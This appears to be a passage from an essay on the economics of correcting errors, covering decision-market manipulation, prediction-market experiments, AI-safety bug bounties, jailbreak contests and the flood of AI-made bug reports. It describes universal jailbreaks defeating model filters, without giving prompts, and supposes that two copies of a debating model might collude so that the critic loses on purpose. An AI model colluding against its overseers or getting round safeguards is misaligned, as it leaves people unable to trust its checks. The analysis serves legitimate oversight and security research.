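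In one example, a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership, which would cost them $180,000. The fail token trades at $1.00. If the proposer doesn't do the work, the pass token is worth only $0.99, but the proposer can offer to buy any number at $1.02 and lose $0.03 on each. If sceptics sell 4 million tokens, the proposer loses $120,000, which is less than the work would cost. The proposal passes, and the organisation pays $300,000 for work that isn't done.

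If sceptics sell 10 million tokens, defending the price without doing the work would cost the proposer $300,000. Doing the work costs less, so the proposer does it, and the pass token is then worth about what the proposer paid for it. The two costs are equal at 6 million tokens. If sceptics sell less than that in total, they make a profit but the work doesn't get done. Selling more gets the work done but eliminates their profit, so each sceptic would prefer the total to stay below 6 million.

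The proposer in this example needs about $4 million to buy the first 4 million tokens, but gets most of it back. If the proposal fails, the trades don't count and the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it. A contract that makes payment depend on the work would prevent this particular trick, if somebody enforces it.

Vagueness can deter sceptics even when they have enough money. In another example, a proposer asks for $750,000 for a trading arrangement that is really worth $150,000, and keeps the partners and terms confidential. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the proposal is bad and a 40% chance that the hidden terms are excellent. Selling a million pass tokens would earn $26,000 in the first case and lose $60,000 in the second. That is an expected loss of $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't trade.

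The sceptic would have to be about 70% sure that the proposal is bad before betting against it. This is the *L*/(*R* + *L*) threshold from the earlier model, with a gain of 26,000 and a loss of 60,000. The proposer has raised *L* without having to hide a flaw in a long argument. Sceptics can't treat secrecy as proof that the proposal is bad, because someone with a good proposal may also hide the details, buy pass tokens cheaply and reveal the good news later.

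The essay's remedy is to have reviewers reject vague or abusive proposals before trading starts. But the reviewers could let their own bad proposals through, so the system again depends on a trusted judge.

A reader objected that such attacks would be more expensive in practice, because traders who see a project pay someone for nothing will expect it to happen again and mark the token down by more than the payment. For example, a proposer might ask for $1 million for useless consulting, which would lower the pass token's value to $0.98. Defending a price of $1.02 would then cost the proposer $0.04 per token, so sceptics would have to sell 25 million tokens before the attack stopped being profitable. If fear of further payments lowered the value to $0.95, they would have to sell only about 14 million. The essay's author replied that each proposal still faces the same 2% test, so passing one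 doesn't by itself make the next more likely to pass.

### Running out of tokens to sell

Sceptics also need tokens to sell, just as the traders betting against Palm needed shares. Hanson points out in *No-Corner Futarchy* that a group holding most of the tokens could keep others from pushing down one of the prices. Ordinary bets don't have this problem because anyone can create more from cash.

Hanson's solution is to trade a capped copy of the token. With a cap of $3, anyone can pay $3 to create two contracts. One pays the token's final price up to $3, and the other pays the rest of the $3. A sceptic who expects the token to fall can create a pair, sell the first contract and keep the second. If the token ends at $0.95, the second contract pays $2.05. He would cancel the vote if the price came close to the cap.

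This removes the shortage of tokens, but the sceptic now has to put up $3 to bet against a token worth about $1. A lower cap would tie up less money and cause more cancelled votes.

### What a conditional price measures

A conditional price can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. The blogger Dynomight devised an example with two coins, which Hanson analyses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organisers flip only the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other.

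A day before trading ends, everyone learns whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, B contracts will pay $1. If it always lands tails, their price will collapse, the organisers will flip coin A, and buyers of B contracts will get their money back. Until the announcement, a B contract is therefore worth almost $1, although A is the better coin. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, traders bid B far above A.

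The organisers avoid harm if they wait for the announcement, because the prices are right by then. In Dynomight's second version, trading is equally likely to end before or after the announcement. A contract on coin B is then worth about $0.74. If trading ended first, the organisers would flip B even if coin A landed heads 70% of the time.

A proposer can create this bias deliberately by leaving an important detail unsettled. In an example from the gatekeeper essay, a $600,000 marketing campaign has a 20% chance of including a valuable promotion. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the promotion and $100,000 without it, so it loses $280,000 on average. But if traders expect the campaign to pass mainly when the promotion comes through, they will price the pass token as if the promotion were likely. The essay notes that its calculation overstates the effect, because some campaigns without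 the promotion would pass too.

Hanson replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after the price forms and before the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends letting the market make the decision, or allowing insiders to trade so that prices reflect what they know. The organisation should also measure prices over a short, announced period just before the decision. If it doesn't know when it will have to decide, it can hold a series of markets in which "wait" is one of the options.

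Critics answer that traders can create the bias themselves. If traders expect a government to approve an expensive monument only when the economy is strong, a bet conditional on approval becomes partly a bet on a strong economy. Its price can then be higher than the price conditional on rejection, even if the monument is a waste of money. Hanson's remedies deal with the decision-maker's information, but here the bias comes from information about the economy scattered among the traders.

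### When most bets never settle

Random decisions remove the bias, because a coin toss carries no information about the economy or a hidden detail. But they do harm when they lead to bad choices. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, which does less harm than adopting bad ones at random. He says this corrects only the estimate of what happens without the proposal.

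Another design leaves nearly all decisions to people. In 99% of cases, the organisation refunds all bets and officials choose after looking at the prices. In the other 1%, it chooses by coin toss and settles the bets. Traders should bet on what each option would cause, because their bets count only when the choice is random.

A manipulator can influence the 99% of decisions made by officials while risking money only in the 1% made by coin flip. Suppose two contractors compete for a contract, and officials choose the one with the higher market price 80% of the time. If the worse contractor props up their own price, they win through the officials with probability 0.99 × 0.8, or 79.2%. The bets on them settle only if the coin decides and picks them, which happens 0.5% of the time. Even if they then lose everything they bet, they break even on average with bets worth 0.792/0.005, or about 158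 times the value of the contract.

| Share of choices made by coin toss | Most the contractor can bet and still break even, as a multiple of the contract's value |
|---|---|
| 1% | 158 |
| 5% | 30 |
| 20% | 6.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 |

This slightly exaggerates the gain, because officials who ignore the higher price 20% of the time would sometimes have chosen the worse contractor anyway. If we count only the extra chance of winning, the multiple at 1% is about 119. Few contractors have that much money, and officials might notice someone betting $100 million to win a $1 million contract. But a much smaller sum would be enough if nobody opposed it.

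An honest trader has little reason to bet against the worse contractor, because those bets settle only 0.5% of the time and otherwise earn nothing. If the market holds the trader's money for a month and savings earn 4% a year, the trader needs a 67% profit on the bets that settle to match a savings account. Settling more bets would help, but it would mean making more of the decisions by coin toss.

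### Do manipulators attract correctors?

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. A manipulator trades at bad prices, so informed traders profit at the manipulator's expense. These expected profits attract more informed traders and pay for more research. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that any particular manipulative trade can move the price. His claim is about the average effect of traders knowing that manipulators may be trading.

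In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator wants the price near a target that other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on prices, because traders expect a push of that size and cancel it out. Greater uncertainty about the target can improve price accuracy, because only someone who has researched the question can tell a manipulator's trade from an informed one.

The effect could be weak in AI oversight, where everyone knows which way the author of a claim wants to push the price. Suppose one software change in ten is faulty, and the vendor always lowers the market price of a fault from 0.10 to 0.01. With *b* at 100, a trader who knows this can push the price back to 0.10 and gain about 14 on average without looking at the change. The reward for then checking it is still 32.5, the same as if the vendor had never traded. The vendor's losses pay for more research only if traders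 are unsure how far it has pushed the price.

The model also assumes that traders don't mind risk, pay no trading costs and have unlimited budgets. With an unlimited budget, the trader in the opening example would welcome each of the vendor's 42 pushes. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs, who answer to their backers, might have to leave the market after a few. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated markets in which a few traders were much richer than the rest. The richer traders could move the price in proportion to their share of the market's money, and the distortion lasted longer when the others copied one another and learned slowly.

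Hanson cites two laboratory experiments to support the theory. In the first, which he ran with Oprea and David Porter, other traders expected the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed as accurate as before. The second, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, rewarded some traders for influencing outsiders who made forecasts from the prices. These traders tried to manipulate the market, but Hanson counts the experiment as another confirmation that manipulators don't reduce accuracy.

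Laboratory markets usually involve students trading on simple puzzles, but Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested 817 real markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly traded with play money and could donate their winnings to charity. For each market, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. The gap between the two manipulated groups began at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty.

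Other traders corrected prices faster when they had more information. On questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, they reversed 47% of the push within a week, compared with 23% on other questions, though this difference was only weakly significant. A second experiment, in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

The experiment measured the effects of particular pushes, not the average effect of expecting manipulators, so it doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea. The markets were also small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers left out any that would have been expensive to move. A larger error would have offered correctors a larger reward. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* at 100, correcting a price from 0.55 to 0.50 earns only about 0.5 on average, so almost any search cost is enough to deter traders from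 correcting it, even though a push of that size could decide a close choice.

### Changing the outcome instead of the price

Correctors can't profit from being right if the manipulator changes the outcome the market pays out on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A trader can buy the contract, then buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push Bitcoin's price above its starting level.

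After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. Part of the resulting price change reversed within the next ten seconds, which is consistent with a temporary push rather than real news. Dai and colleagues looked at the 10% of periods with the most unusual bursts of late trading. When the burst went against a side that Polymarket traders had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary periods.

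The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers chose the accounts partly for their profits in those periods, so some may have been lucky. But as a group the accounts roughly broke even the rest of the time, which suggests they had no general skill at predicting Bitcoin.

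A similar contract lasting fifteen minutes showed little sign of manipulation. Late order flow rose by only about 7%, and there was no detectable reversal. Over a longer period, Bitcoin is more likely to have moved too far from its starting price for a late push to change the outcome.

The first version of the study appeared in June 2026, and Polymarket began settling on an average price that August. Since 14 August, the five-minute contract has used the average over the last sixty seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds has only a sixth of its former effect. Late pushes against the favoured side then stopped changing the result. A group of accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in a similar period after it. Some decline would be likely in any group chosen for its past profits, so the failure of late pushes to change the result is stronger evidence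 that the new rule worked.

A market on AI faults could have the same weakness if it settles on one test run or on whether the vendor confirms a fault by a deadline. The vendor might influence that run or delay the confirmation past the deadline. Averaging many test runs helps against a brief intervention, but not if the vendor trains the system on the test, because that raises every score in the average.

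### Choosing safety research by market

Geodesic, an AI safety startup, used decision markets in autumn 2025 to choose projects for a research training programme in Cambridge. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) lists nine proposals in three groups. For each proposal, people on Manifold bet on five outcomes:

- whether a post about the project on the forum LessWrong would get 50 upvotes
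- whether such a post would get 150
- whether the team would publish a paper within nine months
- whether a leading conference would accept the paper
- whether the paper would get ten citations within a year

Geodesic chose the proposal with the highest average price in each group.

A trader noticed a flaw in the averaging. The markets on conference acceptance and citations counted only if the project produced a paper. One project might have an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Another might have only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to be accepted and to get ten citations. The second project's prices add up to 220, against 180 for the first, although it is half as likely to end with an accepted paper. Geodesic confirmed that it would choose the second project, but thought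 such a case unlikely.

Geodesic did not make any choices at random. Its reasons were that the markets determined the decision and that the project mentors could trade in them, as Hanson recommends. A commenter worried that rewarding upvotes would encourage people to game the forum. Geodesic replied that it used upvotes only to choose between a few ideas, and that researchers gained nothing extra from the upvotes.

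The trial shows that a small organisation can run such markets, but it can't show that they choose better projects. Geodesic cancelled the markets on the six rejected proposals, so the winners can't be compared with them. Some bets on citations may not settle until September 2027, almost two years after traders made them. The trial also gave nobody much to gain by manipulating the choice. A company seeking approval for a new AI system could have far more at stake than the traders who doubt it, as in the cryptocurrency examples.

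### Paying for silence

Someone who makes a faulty claim may find it cheaper to pay the corrector to stay silent than to drive up the price of a correction. In the earlier model, a corrector with a 90% chance of convincing the judge expects to gain 8,500 from a challenge. Suppose the vendor who made the claim would lose a contract worth 200,000 if the error were exposed. The vendor then expects to lose 180,000 from a challenge, so any payment between 8,500 and 180,000 for the corrector's silence leaves both better off. The decision-maker sees only that nobody has challenged the change.

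Paying people to leave an error in place is harder when more people could correct it. If 22 people each know about the fault and would report it if the others kept quiet, the vendor has to pay each of them at least 8,500. The total is at least 187,000, which is more than their silence is worth to the vendor. Anonymity also makes silence harder to buy, because a trader could take the payment and then bet under another name.

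Decision markets can even approve this kind of payment. In an example from the gatekeeper essay, a firm that supports trading in a project's token asks for a $500,000 grant for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its existing support if the proposal fails. The grant lowers the pass token to $0.99, but the threat lowers the fail token to $0.965, so the proposal clears the 2% hurdle. Both prices are right, and no corrector can profit by changing them. Other firms then have a reason to look for ways to threaten the project.

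In a zero-sum debate, the two sides can't both gain from such a deal. Suppose the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. A critic with a 90% chance of exposing an error expects 0.8 points, and the opponent who made the claim expects −0.8. If the critic keeps quiet, the opponent gets 1 and the critic gets −1. The critic therefore needs at least 1.8 points to stay silent, which is exactly what the opponent gains from the silence. The two amounts are equal whatever the critic's chance of winning, so no transfer of points can leave both better off.

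This holds only if the debaters care only about their points. Two copies of the same model might both prefer that the change ship, for example because of a goal they acquired in training, and the critic might then lose on purpose. The fixed total also gives critics a reason to dispute sound claims, as Kenton and colleagues found.

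## Bounties: search, disclosure and legal risk

Unlike a trader in a manipulated market, a bounty hunter doesn't have to hold a losing position against a richer opponent. But the company that offers the bounty also writes the rules, and it judges the report and sets the payment after the hunter has done the work.

Suppose the faulty software change has gone live and a security researcher starts looking for problems in the product, using their own time and computing resources. If the researcher finds nothing, the company pays nothing and doesn't learn that anyone looked, although a careful search that turns up nothing is some evidence that the product is sound.

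A researcher who finds the wrong value must then do the work of writing it up. As of May 2026, the terms of Anthropic's security bounty require a working demonstration and offer no reward if the report lacks the detail to reproduce the fault. The researcher therefore has to hand over the finding before knowing what it will earn, much as an arbitrageur risks losing an idea by explaining it to a bank. Anthropic also forbids researchers to make disclosure conditional on payment, which rules out extortion but leaves them with nothing to bargain with.

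The company pays for the review, and its staff may conclude that the report describes no fault, that the fault is out of scope, or that they already knew about it. Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a fault, and pays one bounty for several faults with the same cause. While it was working on a general fix for one kind of fault in Claude Code, its programming tool, it warned hunters that it would probably close new reports of such faults as duplicates. A hunter can therefore earn nothing for reporting a real fault that is still in the product.

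Suppose the reward is $10,000, one search in five finds a fault, and writing it up costs $500. If the hunter has a 60% chance of being first and reviewers accept 90% of first reports, each fault found is worth $4,900 on average after the write-up, so the hunter can spend at most $980 on a search without expecting to lose money. If other hunters run similar AI tools on the same code and the chance of being first falls to 30%, that maximum falls to $440.

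### What AI companies will pay for

Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems pays up to $7,500. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm, if specific steps would fix them. Harmful behaviour that nobody knows how to train out of a model may not meet that condition.

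The larger rewards are for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its contest on biological safety into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company takes reports of them by email. It has also run an invitation-only programme that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system.

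Secrecy conditions limit who else can use a correction. Anthropic asks hunters in its security programme to tell nobody about a fault until it gives written permission. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for giving permission. Its terms do, however, also refer hunters to the general disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. Until Anthropic gives permission, a hunter who follows the terms cannot tell other companies that rely on the same product about the fault.

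Whether a finding counts as a fault can also change over time. With its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reports of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities and published a draft scale for rating them. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets the lowest rating, zero. The company's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. A hunter's finding could also drop to zero if a rival company released a more capable model before the review.

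Jailbreaks that are hard to discover also score lower on the scale. One that takes months of specialist work scores zero on that part of the scale. This makes sense as a measure of danger, because few attackers would repeat such a search. But a company that based its payments on the scale would pay less for the jailbreaks that took the most work to find.

### Two contests with published results

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on two contests to break a system of filters around a Claude model. In the first, which offered a reward of up to $15,000, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to find a universal jailbreak of a prototype, and none succeeded.

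The second tested a newer version that refused fewer harmless requests. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. That averages about $15 per hour across all participants, but the other 335 earned nothing.

Anthropic had promised only $30,000 of the $55,000 it paid: $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It judged that one of the four jailbreaks was universal, one was borderline and two were not, but chose to pay for all four. The participants could not have counted on the extra $25,000 when they decided how long to search.

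Nobody passed in the first five days of the second contest. If the contest had ended then, its result would have looked like the first contest's, with thousands of hours of searching and no successful attack. The first contest's result is therefore weaker evidence of a sound system than it might seem from the 3,000 hours of searching, although the two contests used different versions of the filters.

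In the second contest, an AI grader judged each answer immediately by comparing it with the answer of a model without safeguards. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but most participants ran it again, and Anthropic estimates that a better grader would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. Quick, consistent rulings reduce the bounty hunter's risk, but they were possible here only because Anthropic had fixed the questions in advance. If a hunter reports an unexpected kind of harm, someone still has to decide whether it counts as harm.

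### When the search itself breaks the rules

Bounty hunters can also be penalised for searching for flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that exposes dangerous behaviour. The companies could close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and losing an account can end other projects that depend on it.

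Lawsuits are a rarer but larger risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted material. Longpre and colleagues note that companies have already used the first law against security researchers, though how it applies to attacks on AI models is complicated.

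In the earlier model, legal risk is part of the cost of searching, because the hunter takes it on before finding anything. If each search carries a 1% chance of a legal dispute that costs $200,000, the expected legal cost is $2,000 per search. If one search in five finds a fault and the reward is $7,500, a search brings in at most $1,500 on average, so the hunter should not start even if the tools are free.

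Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and would waive the terms of service that forbid the tests. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend such researchers and would give them an independent appeal if it did. To separate researchers from attackers, universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access they grant.

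The proposal protects only people whose conduct turns out to have followed the rules, so an attacker who used a jailbreak to cause harm could not gain protection by claiming to be a researcher. A company's promise also could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution or from a lawsuit by a third party.

The evidence that fear holds back research comes mainly from Longpre and colleagues' own experiences and those of people they know. They point out that this evidence leaves out anyone too worried to begin, so we can't tell from it how many searches never happened. But they do describe researchers choosing milder tests to avoid trouble, and preferring Meta's Llama models partly because anyone can download them and test them without an account.

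OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety, though there is some doubt about which activities it covers. Longpre and colleagues were most concerned about who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 they criticised Anthropic for reserving that decision to itself, and its May 2026 terms still reserve it. Those terms also exclude jailbreaks from the programme, so a researcher who looks for jailbreaks can't be sure that Anthropic's promise not to sue applies.

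Tests of AI agents can involve other companies too. OpenAI requires hunters who test an agent's connections to outside tools to follow the terms of whoever runs those tools. A promise from OpenAI would not help a hunter if a tool's operator objected to the test.

### One flaw, several forms

In 2025 Longpre and other researchers studied what happens after someone finds a flaw, and concluded that reporting was neither streamlined nor consistent across organisations. *FLARE-AI* builds on that work by comparing twelve reporting systems. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

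Reporting a flaw takes more work when it affects several companies' models, as some jailbreaks do. Companies that receive a report don't normally pass it on, so the person who found the flaw has to work out whom it affects and fill in a different form for each. *FLARE-AI* proposes a single form with six required fields that can send a report to several developers and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. The form makes disclosure easier, but it doesn't pay for the search or protect the hunter from a lawsuit.

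Lawmakers have concentrated on incidents, meaning events that have already caused harm. According to *FLARE-AI*, the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI Action Plan are beginning to make incident reporting mandatory. A duty to report harm does not legally protect an outsider who finds the fault before it causes any. The closest thing to such protection in the United States is a 2022 Department of Justice policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

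### Why curl stopped paying

AI has made it much easier to write a vulnerability report, even when there is no fault to describe. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, felt the effects early. Their bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,150 each. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted faults that AI models had made up.

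Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to LWN. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent them, Stenberg explained on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

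The invented reports largely disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. By April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Almost all the reporters now seemed to be using AI, mostly well.

Removing the cash reward may have discouraged people from inventing faults, but it can't explain the whole improvement. The project also changed reporting platforms twice in those months, and AI tools became much better at finding real faults. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. People kept sending reports, which shows that many will report faults in curl without being paid, at least when AI makes the search easier.

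Better reports also made more work. Suppose the project received 100 reports in some period of 2025, five of them real, and 200 in a similar period of 2026, 31 of them real. If a review takes four hours and a repair another twenty, the total workload rises from 500 hours to 1,420. For each real vulnerability, Stenberg has to write a patch, work out when the fault entered the code, and publish an explanation for users. In May he was spending nearly all his working days on security reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

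The curl project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, so anyone who found a fault could still exploit it but had no official way to get it fixed. *What the bliss taught us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reports that the maintainers rested, caught up on other work and had no emergencies. None of the companies that use curl bought a support contract for the break. Stenberg expected a queue of reports in August, with more duplicates than usual, and did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

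### Reviewers at the platforms

HackerOne, which handles reports for many organisations, has had the same surge. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the surge to February 2026, when more advanced AI models and tools came out. In March the platform received 46,947 reports, about a quarter of them valid, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne*. It received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier.

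HackerOne responded with AI reviewers of its own. They now process nearly half of all reports, mainly by closing obvious spam and duplicates, and people handle the harder ones. If a researcher comments on a report that an AI reviewer has closed, a person looks at it again. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Review has so far kept up with AI-assisted searching, but this has required more staff and computing.

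Repair is harder to speed up, particularly in free software. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking new reports in 2026 after awarding more than $1.5 million since 2012. It had spent 80% of its money on finding faults and 20% on fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that the balance between finding and fixing had changed. Google also temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, according to SecurityWeek.

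Other companies changed their bounty programmes. Google now favours reports with concrete proof and, ideally, a suggested fix. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as saying that AI has made it much easier to explain a known fault and propose a repair. In July, GitHub, which hosts software projects, cut its public rewards by at least half. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that the reward for a critical fault fell from $20,000–$30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000. Hunters GitHub invites to a separate programme can still earn $30,000 or more.

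### A search that cost $100,000

Even when reporting an error is cheap, finding it can be expensive. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview developed the attack with one researcher over a week. The model's work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's customer prices, and the researcher was not a specialist in the relevant mathematics, according to The Hacker News (2026). A second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, cost about the same.

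The first attack significantly weakened HAWK, but neither result put any system in use at risk, and HAWK's larger versions remained impractical to break.

Few bounties could pay for such a search, even under the table's generous assumption that the company is certain to pay once the hunter has found a qualifying fault. For comparison, the table includes Google's top reward for a complete attack on its Chrome browser, which SecurityWeek reports is $250,000, before a possible bonus of the same size.

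| Bounty | Top reward | Most a hunter should spend if one search in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety problems | $7,500 | $1,500 |
| GitHub, critical fault, public programme | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| GitHub, critical fault, invited hunters | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| OpenAI, universal biological jailbreak | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Google, complete attack on Chrome | $250,000 | $50,000 |

A hunter who spent $100,000 on a search would lose money on the first four bounties even if success were certain, and would need a 40% chance of success to break even on the Chrome reward. The comparison is rough because finding a weakness in a cipher requires a different search from finding a fault in a browser, and most searches cost much less than this one. The $100,000 excludes the researcher's salary. Anthropic did not need a bounty to justify the expense, since it also learned from the work what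 its model could do.

Even an outsider with $100,000 might not have been able to run the search, because Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to prevent abuse. Anthropic also expects Fable 5's safeguards to block bug bounty work until it has a better way to identify legitimate users. These restrictions make attacks harder, but they also leave some honest bounty hunters with weaker tools than the company's own researchers use.

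### Fees, deposits and reputation

The simplest way to discourage bad reports is to charge a fee for every report. Suppose a programme pays $1,000 for a real fault, and someone uses AI to send in reports that each have a 2% chance of acceptance. If the reports cost nothing to write, each one earns $20 on average, so a $25 fee makes them unprofitable. A hunter who has found a real fault and has a 70% chance of acceptance would still expect to make $675.

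A deposit costs honest hunters less. If the programme returns the $25 whenever it accepts a report, the honest hunter loses $7.50 on average and the other hunter loses $24.50, which is still more than the $20 their report would earn. But the company that judges the report shouldn't keep the deposits, because it would then gain by rejecting sound reports. The deposit must also be small, because a large one deters honest hunters, just as it deters honest challengers of outsourced computations.

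Stenberg considered a fee for curl and decided against it. Collecting small payments from people in many countries and handling disputes over them would add work, and some people who had found real faults would not pay. Since curl no longer offers a reward, even a small fee would make every report a loss for its sender. Fees also do little to deter reports that are likely to be right. If AI raises the chance of acceptance from 2% to 15%, each report earns $150 on average, and the $25 fee no longer deters anyone.

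Programmes have made more use of reputation. HackerOne gives each hunter a score, called Signal, based on how many of their past reports were valid. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* describes a system in which companies set a minimum score, but hunters below it can still submit a limited number of reports.

Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) shows how quickly a project can stop letting newcomers report through HackerOne. The maintainers of Node.js, free software for running web applications, received more than 30 reports in a month around the end of 2025, more than they could handle. They set a minimum score but still let newcomers without a score report. By 19 February 2026 they had closed HackerOne to those newcomers, who now have to contact the security team through a chat service.

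Suppose newcomers send a programme 100 reports, of which five are real, and established hunters send 50, of which 15 are real. Turning away the newcomers cuts the reviewers' work by two thirds but loses a quarter of the real faults. The faults lost could also be more severe than the rest. Wang, Banchio and colleagues found that when Google raised its top rewards, a small group of newcomers was far more productive than earlier newcomers. A programme that required a record of past reports might have missed them.

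Identity checks make it harder to escape a bad score by opening a new account. HackerOne now requires them for anyone who reports to a programme that pays. As a result, a hunter who fears a lawsuit can't report for money without identifying themselves to the platform.

GitHub keeps newcomers in its public bounty programme but pays them less than invited hunters for the same work. It invites hunters to the better-paid programme based on the quality of their earlier reports (GitHub, 2026). Until then, a newcomer who finds a critical fault earns a third of what an invited hunter would, and so has only a third of the budget for finding it.

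Newcomers without a track record can prove themselves with a working demonstration. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google's open-source programme now asks for stronger proof because many AI-written reports described faults that could not occur. The hunter has to produce the proof, and the reviewer can check it by running it, whoever sent it. Like an auditor's warnings, this works for a wrong value in software but not for an objection to a research plan.

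## Rare errors: why checking stops paying and how to fund it

Once most faults are gone, a bounty programme offers checkers little to earn, even if it pays promptly for every real fault. Suppose a check of a software change costs 100, always finds a fault if there is one, and earns 1,000 when it does. If one change in five is faulty, a check earns 200 on average. If one in a thousand is faulty, it earns 1 on average, and the reward would have to rise to 100,000 for the checker to break even. In the earlier model, better software lowers *f*, the chance that a search succeeds, but does not change the cost *c*.

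The loss of checking is more serious because the author of a claim may take less care once the checkers have gone, letting faults become common again.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for a check. Suppose the vendor of the coding system can save 500 by skipping its final tests. For simplicity, assume that a fault remains if and only if the vendor skips them. If a checker catches the fault, the vendor saves nothing and loses 2,000.

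In the only equilibrium, the vendor chooses at random whether to run the tests and checkers choose at random whether to examine a change, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by acting differently. If the vendor always ran the tests, checkers would find nothing and stop checking, and the vendor could then safely skip the tests. If the vendor always skipped them, checkers would examine every change, and the vendor would go back to testing.

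Call the share of faulty changes *x* and the share that somebody checks *y*. A checker who earns *R* for a catch breaks even when *xR* = *c*. A vendor who gains *g* from an uncaught fault and loses *P* for a caught one breaks even when (1 − *y*)*g* = *yP*. So

*x* = *c*/*R* and *y* = *g*/(*g* + *P*)

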